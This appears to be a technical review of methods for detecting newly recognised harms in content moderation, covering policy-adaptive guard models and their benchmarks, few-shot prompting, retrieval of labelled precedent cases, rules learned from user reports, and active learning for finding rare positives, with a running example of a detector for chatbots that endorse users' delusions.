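*Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (Piao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) applied five policies to the same 62 pairs of images in a test called SafeEditBench. The most permissive policy allows everything, and the strictest prohibits even a kiss. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small general model, flagged more than half of the images under the policy that allows everything, where every flag is an error. Its F1 under the other four policies, from most permissive to strictest, was 21%, 37%, 71% and 70%. Part of that rise occurs because F1 tends to increase with the share of positives, which is 59% under the strictest policy.

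Piao and colleagues also fine-tuned the model on one policy at a time and conclude that such models cannot generalise across policies. In their most striking case, a model tuned on the most permissive policy passed every image under all five policies. But every training label under that policy was "safe", so the model had been trained to pass everything. Tuning on the strictest policy did far less damage. Accuracy under the most permissive policy fell from 47% to 41%, while F1 under the next two fell from 21% to 19% and rose from 37% to 41%, respectively.

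PolicyShiftBench, a larger test with a better measure, comes from *PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026). It pairs 265 images with 28 policies, written so that nearly every image is allowed under some and prohibited under others. A model gets a "flip pair" right only if it passes an image under a policy that allows it and flags the same image under one that prohibits it. Random guessing would get 25% of these pairs right, and giving the same answer every time would get none.

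The team also trained its own model, PolicyShiftGuard-7B. In the table, "familiar" policies come from the policy family used to train it, and "held-out" policies do not.

| | F1, familiar policies | F1, held-out policies | Flip pairs, held-out policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolicyShiftGuard-7B | 86.8% | 67.0% | 70.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 67.0% | 74.2% | 55.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 57.8% | 57.8% | 48.4% |
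| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.5% | 27.0% | 11.8% |
| GuardReasoner-VL-3B | 63.6% | 54.7% | 2.2% |
| People | 89.1% | 91.1% | not measured |

F1 is a poor measure here because about half of the items are positive. A classifier that flagged everything would score about 67%, the same as PolicyShiftGuard on held-out policies. The flip pairs, where the correct verdict changes with the policy, separate the models much better. GuardReasoner, a specialised guard model, almost never changed its verdict correctly. PolicyShiftGuard did so most often, but its F1 was about 20 points lower on unfamiliar policies, where Gemini 3 Flash had higher F1 and accuracy. People who read the same policies were right about nine times in ten, so the rules were clear enough to apply.

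In text-based tests, too, models have an advantage on their own developers' benchmarks. In *AdaGuard*, Feng, Ding and colleagues (2026) trained guard models to judge the actions of AI agents, such as sending a document or changing a record, under policies of 1 to 100 rules. Like CoPE's developers, they changed the policy while keeping the recorded behaviour fixed, and they also changed the behaviour under a fixed policy. Their 4-billion-parameter model was right on 89% of their own test examples, compared with 64% for DynaGuard-8B. On DynaGuard's own benchmark, DynaBench, AdaGuard scored 72% and DynaGuard 80%.

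Pham and colleagues found larger swings in scores between benchmarks. PolicyGuard-4B, a guard model trained to detect policy violations, had an F1 of 88% on PolicyGuardBench and 7% on ATBench, a test made of long records of agents at work. GPT-5.2 scored 82% and 67% on the same two tests. A company facing a new harm does not know whether the harm resembles anything in a guard model's training data, so these results suggest that a strong general model is the safer first choice, though it may not be the best one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 63% on PolicyGuardBench, and the gap between Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on flip pairs is larger than most of the gains from specialised training. Comparing two or three models on the company's own first batch of labels would be more informative than any of these tables.

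### Exceptions and long lists of rules

Real policies have many rules, and some rules cancel others. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can apply such policies, using 1,000 invented conversations, each paired with three policies. The first policy has about 16 independent rules. The second adds exceptions and conditions, bringing the total to about 29 rules. The third has about 33 rules written in an invented framework with its own vocabulary, so the model cannot rely on what it already knows about safety. The model has to list every rule that the conversation violates, and the table gives the share of cases in which the whole list was right.

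| Model | Independent rules | With exceptions and conditions | Invented framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 58.1% | 30.4% | 13.7% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |

Zhang and colleagues attribute the drop between the first two columns to the difficulty of exceptions and conditions. For GPT-5.5, the number of rules may be enough to explain it. If its errors were independent, getting 54% of the 16-rule lists right would mean judging each rule correctly about 96% of the time. At that rate, it would get 33% of the 29-rule lists right, close to the 35.3% it achieved. The number of rules cannot explain the result for gpt-oss-safeguard, which fell to 2% when the same calculation predicts 18%. It recovered to 42% when the researchers asked about one rule at a time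 and supplied that rule's exceptions. So the model can apply a rule with its exceptions, but it does much worse when it has to work through the whole policy.

The invented framework is harder for every model. Of the three, it is the closest to a new harm, but it is an unusually severe test because a company would rarely write its policy in made-up terms. Some of the models' apparent errors are probably mistakes in the answer key, which language models produced. Experts who checked a sample of the key agreed with it just over 90% of the time.

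The models' mistakes are relevant to classifying delusions. GPT-5.5 sometimes mistook a statement that the chatbot had denied or attributed to someone else for the chatbot's own view. A classifier that did this would flag a reply that repeats the user's belief about aircraft to dispute it. Models also applied exceptions too readily, when only one phrase resembled the condition. In the screenplay case, the word "scene" might trigger the exclusion for fiction even after the user had stopped writing fiction.

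It would make sense to split the draft policy into separate questions: whether the claim is delusional, whether the chatbot endorses it, and whether the conversation is still fiction at that point. More reasoning also helps with complicated policies. On a score that allows near-misses, GPT-5.5 did 5.5 points better at its highest reasoning setting than at its lowest on policies with exceptions, and 14.5 points better on the invented frameworks. The setting made little difference on independent rules.

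General models sometimes refuse to judge harmful material. GPT-5.5 refused 7.9% of the cases and Claude Opus 4.7 refused 5.1%, and the scores above exclude those cases. The developer has to decide whether a refusal counts as a flag.

### Wording and order

A model's classifications can depend on a policy's layout and punctuation as well as its wording. In *Policy-as-Prompt*, Palla, Redondo García and colleagues (2025) tested this at Spotify on 2,115 labelled playlist requests from users. GPT-4o-mini sorted the requests into categories such as hate, self-harm and "not violating", using several versions of the same policies. It was most accurate with a version that had bullet points and sections, and least accurate with a wordy version.

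Two other versions, one with altered punctuation and one with more concise phrasing, had almost identical accuracy, at 78.90% and 78.97%, but they produced different verdicts on some requests, and their accuracy differed from one category to another. Two prompts that are each wrong on 21% of items could in principle produce different verdicts on as many as 42%. A developer who checks only overall accuracy after editing a prompt might therefore miss that the system now blocks messages it used to allow. Comparing the old and new verdicts item by item would reveal these changes without requiring labels.

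The order of the rules matters too, at least in training. When Song and colleagues shuffled the policies and their identifiers during the first stage of training, their 7-billion-parameter model's average F1 rose from 65.7% to 72.9%. Without shuffling, the model had apparently learned to rely on a policy's position in the list. But shuffling also made the model worse at following changed rules. Its score on flip pairs under held-out policies fell by 9.7 points, and recovered only when the team trained it directly on pairs of policies under which the same image gets opposite verdicts.

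The best-known evidence that the order of examples matters comes from Zhao and colleagues' 2021 paper on contextual calibration. They found that rearranging the same few examples could move GPT-3 from near-chance accuracy to near the best results of the time. The effect is probably smaller in current models, which are far more capable, but neither the Spotify study nor the image studies measured it for moderation. A developer can check for this by shuffling the examples a few times and counting how many verdicts change.

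### What a few examples add

In *SafeVision*, Xu, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested few-shot prompting on eight categories of harm that their image classifier had not been trained to detect: alcohol, blood, bullying, cocaine, fire, guns, gambling and cults. Each model received a policy and four example text descriptions written from the category definitions, so the method needed no labelled images of the new harm. The 8-billion-parameter SafeVision model performed about as well as GPT-4o and far better than two specialised guard models.

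The guns, cocaine and fire categories largely overlap with two categories in SafeVision's training data, one for weapons and substance abuse and the other for disasters and emergencies. Bullying, gambling and cults are therefore better stand-ins for a harm that nobody had anticipated.

The team varied the number of examples from zero to ten. SafeVision-8B improved up to four examples and then got worse, which Xu and colleagues attribute to the model focusing too much on the examples. GPT-4o's accuracy hardly changed, probably because the examples only restated the definition and gave a strong model little to learn. The 2-billion-parameter version of SafeVision did poorly no matter how the team presented the examples, because it kept assigning images to the categories from its training. A small model may therefore be a bad choice for a new harm, even with good examples.

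At Spotify, accuracy rose on average as Palla and colleagues added facts and examples to the policies, although the gain varied between categories. They added both together, so the result does not show how much the examples contributed. The gain is consistent with the poor performance of the wordy version, which was longer but contained no new information.

Examples are therefore most likely to help when they show how to label cases that the policy leaves unclear. For the delusion detector, the chatbot's answer about the screenplay heroine would be a useful example because two careful readers of the policy could disagree about how to label it. A chatbot telling a user that he is the Messiah would add little because the definition already covers it.

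Examples in the prompt can mislead the model when the positives share a feature unrelated to the harm. If every positive concerns a physics theory and every negative concerns a novel, the model may start to flag physics. Matched pairs would reduce this risk. A pair could show the same user message about an engine that needs no fuel, followed in one example by a reply that accepts the claim and in the other by a reply that disputes it. This idea comes from the paired training that worked for PolicyShiftGuard, but none of these studies tested it in a prompt. The balance of positives and negatives may also matter, since a prompt with five positives and one negative could push the model towards flagging.

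A developer has to exclude any example in the prompt from the set used to choose the threshold, or the classifier will look better than it is. If there are only 40 positives, using four as examples leaves 36 for everything else. A developer with more labeled cases than fit in a prompt can retrieve the few most similar to each new item and include only those.

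## Can a store of decided cases replace retraining?

If a company retrieves similar labelled cases for each new item, it can keep most of its knowledge of a harm in a library of those cases. It adds cases to cover a new harm and relabels the affected cases when the policy changes. The underlying models stay the same, so an update can take effect within hours.

### From an item to its nearest cases

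An embedding model converts a text into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The system embeds every case in the library once and stores the results. When a new item x arrives, the system embeds it too and measures its similarity to a stored case i, usually by the cosine of the angle between their vectors, z_x and z_i:

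similarity(x, i) = (z_x · z_i) / (‖z_x‖ ‖z_i‖)

A similarity of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction. The system then takes the k most similar cases and either holds a vote among their labels or puts the cases in a language model's prompt. Voting takes little compute, and a reviewer can look up the cases behind any verdict, but it cannot account for how the new item differs from those cases. A language model can account for these differences, but its verdict may reflect a concept of the harm learned in training rather than the labels.

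### Adding cases to a fixed classifier

*Class-RAG* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2024) describes an early system of the second kind, which Meta built to classify requests to image generators. For each new request, the system retrieves the two nearest safe and two nearest unsafe requests, each with a short explanation, and passes them to an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Meta had fine-tuned that model on about 61,000 labelled requests.

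The classifier did badly on requests from a different source when it used its original library. Its area under the precision-recall curve, which averages precision over all levels of recall and is 1 for a perfect classifier, was 0.229. Adding 1,691 cases to the library, mostly from the new source, raised the area to 0.791 without retraining.

A small share of the cases produced much of the improvement. The score rose from 0.235 to 0.501 with 212 added cases and to 0.677 with all 1,691, averaged over the original requests and eight disguised versions of them, such as versions with typing errors. But the team had picked those cases from a pool of 9,264 labelled examples. The test was also easier than it looks, because its unsafe requests came from one collection and its safe ones were photo captions from another. A retrieved case could therefore help just by indicating which collection a request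 came from.

Chen and colleagues also reversed every label in the original library. The verdict changed to unsafe for 99% of the safe requests, but to safe for only 12% of the unsafe ones. They attribute this difference to the safety training of the underlying Llama model. A company using such a classifier could tighten its policy by relabelling cases, but might find it hard to loosen it.

### Relabelling after a policy change

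CaseLaw, a system from the Chinese social network Xiaohongshu, avoids this problem by letting the cases vote. Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Case as Judge*, describe how it handles a post:

1. A model called NoteCap extracts six to eight suspicious passages word for word, and adds the post's main claim, topic, subtopic and type of expression. It also works from images, video frames and transcribed speech.
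2. An embedding model turns this extract into a vector.
3. The system retrieves the 16 most similar cases from the library.
4. Each case has its own similarity threshold, and votes only if the post is at least that similar to it.
5. The label with the most votes wins, and average similarity breaks ties. If no case qualifies to vote, the post goes to a human reviewer.

The team uses separate labelled posts to set each case's threshold, balancing the violations the case catches against the safe posts it wrongly flags. Cases whose harm is only implied get higher thresholds. In a library for endorsed delusions, a reply telling a user that he is the Messiah could have a low threshold, because most replies close to it would also violate the policy. The reply about the screenplay heroine would need a high one, because a lot of ordinary fiction is close to it.

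Lu and colleagues tested CaseLaw on 50,000 posts about antagonism between men and women, which 20 moderators had sorted into four levels of risk. They put 40,000 of the posts in the library and used the rest for validation and testing. They then added four exemptions to the policy, including one for factual complaints about a single person that do not generalise to a gender. This changed the labels on 10,000 of the 50,000 posts. The table gives precision and recall averaged over the four levels.

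| Method | Precision / recall, original policy | Precision / recall, revised policy |
|---|---|---|
| CaseLaw | 84.6% / 83.9% | 82.9% / 82.8% |
| Class-RAG | 79.5% / 78.6% | 66.0% / 66.1% |
| Fine-tuned model | 77.2% / 76.6% | 65.1% / 65.6% |
| Retrieved examples with their old labels | 64.9% / 64.9% | 54.1% / 53.8% |
| Policy in the prompt, no examples | 49.8% / 49.8% | 45.9% / 46.1% |

CaseLaw lost less than two points, while the fine-tuned model lost more than ten. But the paper does not describe retraining the fine-tuned model on the revised labels, and the model's score suggests that it wasn't retrained. Without retraining, a classifier would still be right on about 77% of the posts whose labels stayed the same, which are 80% of the total, and wrong on most of the others. It would score just over 61%, plus a little for the changed posts it happened to get right, and the fine-tuned model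 scored about 65%. The experiment is good evidence that relabelling keeps a library current, but it provides little evidence about whether relabelling beats retraining on the same new labels.

Relabelling also takes work because moderators have to find the affected cases. At Xiaohongshu, they search by keyword and by similarity to a few examples, then read the results. Any case they miss keeps its old label, which still counts as a vote in new decisions. If the changed labels were spread evenly, about 8,000 cases in the library needed new labels.

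### The labels behind "training-free" updates

Lu and colleagues call this method training-free, which is true of the updates. But before the first update, the team had trained NoteCap on 100,000 annotated posts, filled the library with 40,000 labelled cases and used another 5,000 to set thresholds. Including the test set, the total was 150,000 annotated posts. At 300 careful labels each per week, roughly the pace Meta's researchers describe, the 20 moderators would need almost seven weeks to label the library alone.

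The platform can reuse the extractor for other harms, but it has to build a new library for each. In the team's tests, the average F1 rose with the size of the library, from 64% with 1,000 cases to 72% with 5,000, 78% with 20,000 and 84% with 40,000. A company with a few hundred labels for a new harm would start with a smaller library than any of these.

The extractor may be easier to replace, although it matters a great deal. On a balanced set of 2,000 posts, precision on violating posts was 67% when the system embedded the raw text and 88% when it embedded NoteCap's extracts. When GPT-6.1-sol, a general model, wrote the extracts, precision was 95% on violating posts and 80% on safe posts, compared with 96% and 85% for NoteCap. All four figures in this comparison are inflated because they come from the posts used to set the thresholds. Still, a company could reasonably begin with a general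 model and skip the 100,000 annotations. The main drawback is that GPT-6.1-sol's extracts varied from run to run, which changed the five nearest cases for about one post in ten.

The library's composition matters as well as its size. When the most common label had eight times as many cases as the rarest, average F1 fell from 84% to 69%. A library filled from ordinary traffic, where a harm might be one message in a thousand, would be far more imbalanced, so somebody has to select the negatives. F1 also fell, to 70%, when three-quarters of the 40,000 cases were in clusters of near-duplicates, which was lower than with a library of only 5,000 cases. Copies of one incident can take up most of the 16 places in a vote.

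### Rules drawn from user reports

Far fewer labels may be enough if a model turns them into rules. *LiSA* (Kim, Miculicich et al., 2026), from Google and Seoul National University, tested this on guard models that judge whether an AI agent should take an action, such as passing on somebody's personal information. At the end of each simulated day, the system received the guard's mistakes with their correct labels, as if users had reported them. A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, then wrote up to three general rules from the day's reports. One rule allows people in confidential roles to share public information, such as an event's schedule.

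General rules fail when similar cases have opposite labels, so LiSA groups similar reports. If a group contains both labels, LiSA writes a pair of local rules that state the differences. In one example, it was appropriate to mention that a friend had attended a public lecture, but not that the friend had attended a meeting of a radical fringe group.

A rule drawn from a few reports may be wrong, so LiSA ignores general rules until they have enough support. Suppose a rule has been right s times and wrong c times. If every level of accuracy was equally likely at the start, the rule's true accuracy now follows a Beta(1 + s, 1 + c) distribution, and LiSA uses a low quantile of it as the measure of trust:

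trust = Q_δ(Beta(1 + s, 1 + c))

At the 10% quantile (δ = 0.1), there is a 90% chance that a rule's true accuracy is higher than its trust. For a rule that has never been wrong, trust is 0.1^(1/(s + 1)), where s is the number of confirmations. One confirmation gives 0.1^(1/2), or about 0.32, and twenty give 0.1^(1/21), or about 0.90. Kim and colleagues used the stricter 5% quantile and required a trust of at least 0.55. A rule reaches that after five confirmations, or after seven if it has also been wrong once. Local rules do not have to meet this requirement.

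The early counts are weaker evidence than the formula assumes. A new rule gets a confirmation for every report in that day's batch with the matching label, even if the report is about something else. A batch of eight reports with the matching label and one with the other would put a rule into use on its first day.

The results are still good. The table shows F1 at the end of the simulation, averaged over three benchmarks, two on privacy and one on harmful agent tasks.

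| Method | All reports correct | 20% of reports wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Guard with no memory | 0.818 | 0.818 |
| Similar past cases in the prompt | 0.891 | 0.863 |
| General rules only | 0.936 | 0.857 |
| LiSA | 0.962 | 0.917 |

Removing the trust test made little difference when every report was correct, leaving F1 at 0.959. With a fifth of the reports wrong, removing the test cut F1 from 0.917 to 0.854, and replacing it with the rule's raw accuracy gave 0.883. The local rules mattered more when reports were correct, and F1 fell to 0.931 without them.

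Each benchmark supplied only 300 to 500 items for learning, and LiSA received labels only for the guard's mistakes, so it probably needed about 100 corrections or fewer per benchmark. Its performance depended heavily on the model that wrote the rules. When a small model wrote them, F1 was 0.915, even with correct reports.

The simulation assumed that users report every mistake, but they would not do so when a chatbot endorses their delusions. A user who believes in an engine that needs no fuel has no reason to complain when the chatbot agrees, while a novelist does have a reason when the detector blocks a scene. The reports would therefore be mostly of false alarms, and LiSA would assign more confidence to rules that let more through. Kim and colleagues introduced random errors into the reports, and acknowledge that errors in real reports may be systematic.

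### Better judgment or more flags

A store of cases can also change how much a model flags without making it better at telling positives from negatives. Mazzoni and Failla (2026) separated these two effects in *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*. System One Models take instructions in ordinary language but return only a choice, a probability or a score. The researchers asked two of them, Jev and Laya, the same question about each post, with and without the five most similar labelled posts. They measured discrimination by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive scores higher than a randomly chosen negative. AUROC does not depend on the threshold, and guessing gives 0.5.

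| Test set | Model | AUROC, without → with cases | Accuracy, without → with cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive tweets (OLID) | Jev | 0.789 → 0.816 | 70% → 74% |
| | Laya | 0.800 → 0.702 | 75% → 53% |
| Offensive posts (HateXplain) | Jev | 0.749 → 0.755 | 56% → 63% |
| | Laya | 0.604 → 0.515 | 56% → 43% |
| Bluesky posts (ModerationBench) | Jev | 0.902 → 0.940 | 84% → 87% |
| | Laya | 0.658 → 0.723 | 62% → 51% |

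Precedents improved Jev's discrimination on all three sets. On the tweets, they led Laya to flag 74% of posts instead of 34%, and its discrimination got worse. On HateXplain, Laya flagged 97% of posts with precedents and was barely better than guessing, yet its F1 rose from 57% to 59%, so a developer who checked only F1 would have concluded that the precedents helped. On the Bluesky posts, Laya became better at ranking but flagged so many that its accuracy still fell. The study covered only two models, so it can't show which kind of response is more common, and a developer would need to run the same comparison on its own model.

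The choice of precedents may matter as much as the choice of model. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) tested models on the Bluesky posts with ten examples of each kind of violation and ten safe posts in the prompt. The models flagged too many posts when the examples were the moderated posts most similar to the new one. They did better with typical examples of each violation, but Gemini 3.5 still did no better than with the written policy (an F1 of 0.59 against 0.60) and cost 2.7 times as much to run. The two scores are effectively equal, because only about 27 of the 1,000 random posts in that comparison were violations.

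The safe examples in that study came from a separate collection, so the closest precedents were probably nearly all violations. Mazzoni and Failla retrieved the closest posts regardless of label, which helped Jev on the same benchmark. The two studies used different models and inputs, but the imbalance between violations and safe examples in the prompt may explain the excess flags.

### Missing precedents and misleading ones

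Retrieval helps least when a harm is so new that the library has nothing like it. Mazzoni and Failla show this with comments that broke the rules of various Reddit communities. Jev named the right rule for 26.5% of violations when it had only past cases and could choose only among the rules they involved, and for 43.9% when it also had the full list of rules. The right rule appeared among the retrieved cases about half the time for violations of civility rules, but 8% of the time for violations of rules about location.

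The store has no decided cases of a new harm. If a chatbot endorsed a delusion, the system would retrieve role-play, sympathetic replies and help with physics. Most of these would be labelled harmless, so the vote would wrongly label the message harmless. Strict thresholds would send the message to a reviewer, but they would also send many harmless messages.

The company can avoid this by keeping the written policy in the prompt and adding precedents as it collects them. On a test of Facebook's hate-speech policy, adding five similar cases to the full set of 41 rules raised Jev's share of exactly correct verdicts from 29% to 52%.

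Close precedents can also mislead, because embeddings often reflect a text's topic more than what it asserts. A reply that disputes a delusion can share nearly all its vocabulary with one that accepts it. If the library contains only replies that accept delusions, the system is likely to flag replies that dispute them. Matched pairs should help, as in a few-shot prompt. *MEMBRANE* (Choi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) paired each harmful request to an AI agent with a harmless one that resembled it. Its guard refused 7–14% of harmless requests, while earlier guards with growing memories refused 28–53%.

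The company could also change what it embeds. If it has split the policy into separate questions, it could embed a model's answers to those questions, which might move replies with opposite labels further apart. CaseLaw's gains from extracting fields make this worth trying, though those fields were designed for a different harm.

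## Which examples should people label first?

Every method so far needs some labelled positives to set a threshold, fill a prompt or stock a library. The company building the delusion detector would have to read about a thousand randomly chosen messages to find one. Active learning reduces this work by using the current model to choose which messages people label next.

The evidence for active learning is strongest when positives are rare and the main task is finding them. When the pool already contains many positives, more elaborate selection rules often do little better than random selection.

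### The loop

Active learning usually runs in rounds:

1. The team labels a small starting set that contains both positives and negatives.
2. It trains a classifier on those labels.
3. The classifier scores a large pool of unlabelled messages.
4. The team uses a selection rule to pick a batch from the pool, often 50 or 100 messages.
5. People label the batch, and the team adds it to the training set.
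6. The team retrains the classifier and returns to step 3, until the budget runs out or accuracy stops improving.

For *Reassessing Active Learning Adoption in Contemporary NLP*, Romberg, Schröder and colleagues (2025) surveyed 144 people who work on language technology. They collected details of 33 recent projects with human labellers, 39% of which had stopped when the money ran out. Respondents rated active learning as effective in about two-thirds of the projects, though the survey partly recruited people who had published on the method.

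### Rules for choosing a batch

Uncertainty sampling, the most common rule in that survey, picks the messages the classifier is least sure about. One measure of uncertainty is entropy:

H(x) = −Σ_y P(y | x) log₂ P(y | x)

Here P(y | x) is the probability the classifier gives to label y for message x. A message with a score of 0.5 has an entropy of 1 bit, while a score of 0.9 gives 0.47 bits and 0.99 gives 0.08. Another measure is the margin between the two most probable labels, ŷ₁ and ŷ₂, where a small margin means high uncertainty:

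margin(x) = P(ŷ₁ | x) − P(ŷ₂ | x)

With only two labels, both measures rank messages identically, because they depend only on how close the score is to 0.5. The rule's main weakness is that it can select many similar messages. If one message from a long screenplay scores 0.5, forty others from the same conversation may too, and labelling all of them improves the classifier little more than labelling one.

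A team can also train several models on different random samples of the labels, and pick the messages on which they disagree. Lowell, Lipton and Wallace (2018), in *Practical Obstacles to Deploying Active Learning*, did this with ten models and measured disagreement as follows:

disagreement(x) = (1/C) Σ_c Σ_y P_c(y | x) log₂ [P_c(y | x) / P̄(y | x)]

C is the number of models, P_c is the probability from model c, and P̄ is the models' average probability. If two models score a message 0.9 and 0.1, their average is 0.5 and their disagreement is 0.53 bits. If both score it 0.5, the average is the same but the disagreement is zero. The measure therefore ranks messages whose classification the existing labels don't settle above messages that every model scores near 0.5.

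Diversity rules spread the labels out. The simplest version groups the pool into clusters by embedding and takes a few messages from each. The core-set method repeatedly picks the message farthest from anything already labelled:

next message = argmax over x in the pool of [min over s in the labelled set of d(x, s)]

where d is the distance between two embeddings. This prevents repetition, but in ordinary chatbot traffic nearly every cluster consists of negatives, so most of the labels would go to recipes and coding questions.

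For a rare harm, it often makes more sense to search for positives directly. The team can label the highest-scoring messages, or those most similar to the positives it already has. In *SIMILAR* (2021), Kothawade, Killamsetty and colleagues tested several ways to score a whole batch A against a set Q of known rare examples. One of them is:

value(A) = Σ_{i∈Q} max_{j∈A} s_ij + Σ_{j∈A} max_{i∈Q} s_ij

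Here s_ij is the similarity between items i and j. The first sum is high when the batch contains something close to every known example, and the second is high when every item in the batch is close to at least one known example. Methods of this type beat earlier selection rules by roughly 5–18% on images with rare classes.

Searching by similarity mostly finds more of what the team already knows about. *A Cost-Effective LLM-based Approach to Identify Wildlife Trafficking in Online Marketplaces* (2025) reduced this problem by clustering the advertisements and using a multi-armed bandit algorithm to choose which clusters to sample. The algorithm samples more from clusters that have produced positives, but still tries the others from time to time.

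### The cold start

None of these rules works well until the classifier can recognize some positives. Researchers call this the cold-start problem. With a new harm, the company may have no positive examples, so it has to find the first ones by other means.

*Agile Modeling* (Stretcu, Vendrow and colleagues at Google, 2023) describes a system that uses text search to find the first images to label. It is built for people with no training in machine learning. The user describes a concept, such as "gourmet tuna", in a few phrases, and can add phrases for things that resemble it but don't count, such as canned tuna. An embedding model places phrases and images in the same vector space, so the system can retrieve the 100 images nearest to each phrase. The user labels 100 of the retrieved images, and the system trains a very small classifier on their embeddings. The user then labels 100 more images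 in each of five rounds of margin sampling from a pool of ten million.

Fourteen volunteers each built a classifier this way, in 24 minutes on average. With the first 100 labels, the classifiers were about as good as ranking images by their similarity to the description. Measured by the area under the precision-recall curve, they were at least 3% better than that ranking after five minutes of the user's time, and 16% better after 24 minutes. But volunteers needed only 1.7 seconds to judge an image. If judging a chatbot message and its context took a minute, the same 600 labels would take ten hours.

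For delusions, the search phrases could be made-up replies, such as "your discovery overturns modern physics". The search would also return replies that dispute such discoveries, which at this stage are the most useful negative examples for training the classifier.

For text, a prompted language model is probably a better way to start, because it can apply the draft policy. *LAUD* (2025) describes a system that starts the loop with an off-the-shelf model for this reason. At a base rate of 0.1%, we worked out a precision of 8% earlier, so people who label only flagged messages find one positive in about 12. Finding 200 positives then takes roughly 2,400 labels, instead of 200,000 with random sampling. But these people never see the positives that the model missed.

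The company could start labeling before its definition is final. A successor to the Google system, described in *Agile Deliberation* (2025), shows users borderline images while they are still defining a concept. In a user study, it produced better classifiers than either a manual or a fully automated approach.

The search that supplies the first positives also limits what the loop finds later. Silcock and Löwe (2026), in *Active Learning for Finding a Needle in a Haystack*, tested this on social media comments, 1.3% of which were hate speech against a religious group. They started with 50 negatives and 50 positives, all of the positives against Muslims, and measured how much hate speech against other religions the final classifier caught. With uncertainty sampling it caught 2%, less than with random sampling. The classifier had probably learned to score hate speech against other religions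 near zero, and uncertainty sampling skips comments with scores that low.

Discriminative active learning did far better, at 55%. It trains a second classifier to tell labelled messages from unlabelled ones, then picks the messages that look least like anything labelled so far. But precision stayed below 0.2 under every rule. On an easier task with news articles, almost every rule recovered the missing topic. Delusions seem closer to the hate speech case, since starting with replies about physics theories would give a team little help in finding replies about persecution.

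### OpenAI's search for rare harms

The best-known demonstration on real traffic is OpenAI's moderation classifier, built in 2022 and described by Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2023) in *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*. To choose what to label, they took some messages at random, some that scored above a threshold for a harm, and some that scored close to 0.5.

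To measure the benefit, the team ran the process twice, once with this mixture and once with random sampling alone. Both runs started from 6,000 labelled examples from public data. In each of three rounds, the current model scored 500,000 messages from OpenAI's traffic, and the team added about 2,000 of them to the training set. For five of the eight categories, the table gives the share of selected messages that were positive.

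| Category | Random sampling | Active learning | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 1.49% | 25.53% | 17.1 |
| Harassment | 0.55% | 6.41% | 11.7 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 0.24% | 2.42% | 10.1 |
| Self-harm | 0.09% | 1.85% | 20.6 |
| Threatening hate | 0.03% | 0.67% | 22.3 |

Finding 200 self-harm positives by labeling random messages would take 200 / 0.0009, or about 222,000 labels. With active learning it would take 200 / 0.0185, or about 11,000. That is 95% fewer, but at 300 labels a week it would still take about 36 weeks. A search for self-harm alone might have been quicker, because this one covered eight categories at once and used some of its labels on random messages.

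The ratios for the rarest harms are imprecise. If the random column covers the 6,000 or so messages chosen in three rounds, the self-harm figure is based on about five positives and the threatening hate figure on about two. Elsewhere in the paper, Markov and colleagues put self-harm at 0.04% of user prompts. At that rate, random sampling would need 500,000 labels to find about 200 examples. Active learning still clearly found more violations, since about 40% of the messages it chose violated some policy, compared with 3.4% of the random ones.

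A company building a classifier for a new harm has no public data to start from. OpenAI had this problem with self-harm and graphic violence, so it used GPT-3 to write the first examples.

### Abusive language at three base rates

To vary the base rate, Kirk, Vidgen and Hale (2022), in *Is More Data Better?*, built pools of 20,000 from Wikipedia comments and tweets that other researchers had labelled for abuse. In each pool, 50%, 10% or 5% of the examples were abusive. Labelling started with 20 examples found by keyword, and uncertainty sampling then added 50 at a time. The table shows how many labels a small pretrained language model needed to reach 90% of the score it achieved with all 20,000.

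| Share abusive | Wikipedia comments | Tweets |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 170 | 170 |
| 10% | 170 | 220 |
| 5% | 220 | 300 |

Most of the reduction from 20,000 labels comes from the pretrained model, which learns quickly from almost any few hundred examples, rather than from active learning. On the Wikipedia comments, random sampling needed only about 320 labels at both 10% and 5% abuse. Uncertainty sampling needed 150 fewer at 10% and 100 fewer at 5%.

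The target, 90% of the full score, was also fairly easy to reach. Kirk and colleagues used macro F1, which averages the F1 for abusive and for harmless comments. For Wikipedia comments at 5% abuse, the target was about 0.73. If F1 on the harmless comments was around 0.97, which is plausible when they make up 95% of the total, F1 on the abusive ones was only about 0.48.

Kirk and colleagues conclude that active learning helps more when abuse is rarer, because uncertainty sampling kept selecting abusive comments until the labelled set was nearly balanced, even though the pool was not. Their lowest base rate was 5%, fifty times that of a harm found in 0.1% of messages. At 0.1%, 320 random labels would most likely contain no positives, so searching for positives should have a much larger advantage over random sampling.

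### Google's curated pairs

The 10,000-fold reduction that Krause and Chang advertise comes from a method that combines uncertainty with diversity and starts from a prompted model. For an advertising policy such as the one on clickbait, it works like this:

1. A language model with a prompt that describes the policy labels a large sample of advertisements as clickbait or benign.
2. The system clusters the two groups separately. Some clickbait clusters overlap with benign ones, which suggests that the model cannot tell them apart well.
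3. Within each overlapping pair of clusters, the system finds the advertisements that lie closest together but have opposite labels.
4. Experts judge these pairs. If there are too many, the pairs that cover more of the space take priority.
5. The team splits the expert labels at random into a set for fine-tuning and a set for evaluation.
6. It fine-tunes the model and repeats the process, until the model agrees with the experts as well as they agree with one another, or stops improving.

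The search greatly raises the share of positives. Less than 1% of advertisements in Google's traffic are clickbait, but about 40% of the curated examples were positive. Each pair also isolates an important distinction, as do the matched pairs suggested for a few-shot prompt.

Krause and Chang compared two small Gemini models trained on about 100,000 crowdsourced labels with the same models trained on the curated expert labels. The figures are Cohen's kappa between each model and the experts.

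| Model and task | 100,000 crowd labels | Curated expert labels | Agreement among experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 billion parameters, easier task | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.81 |
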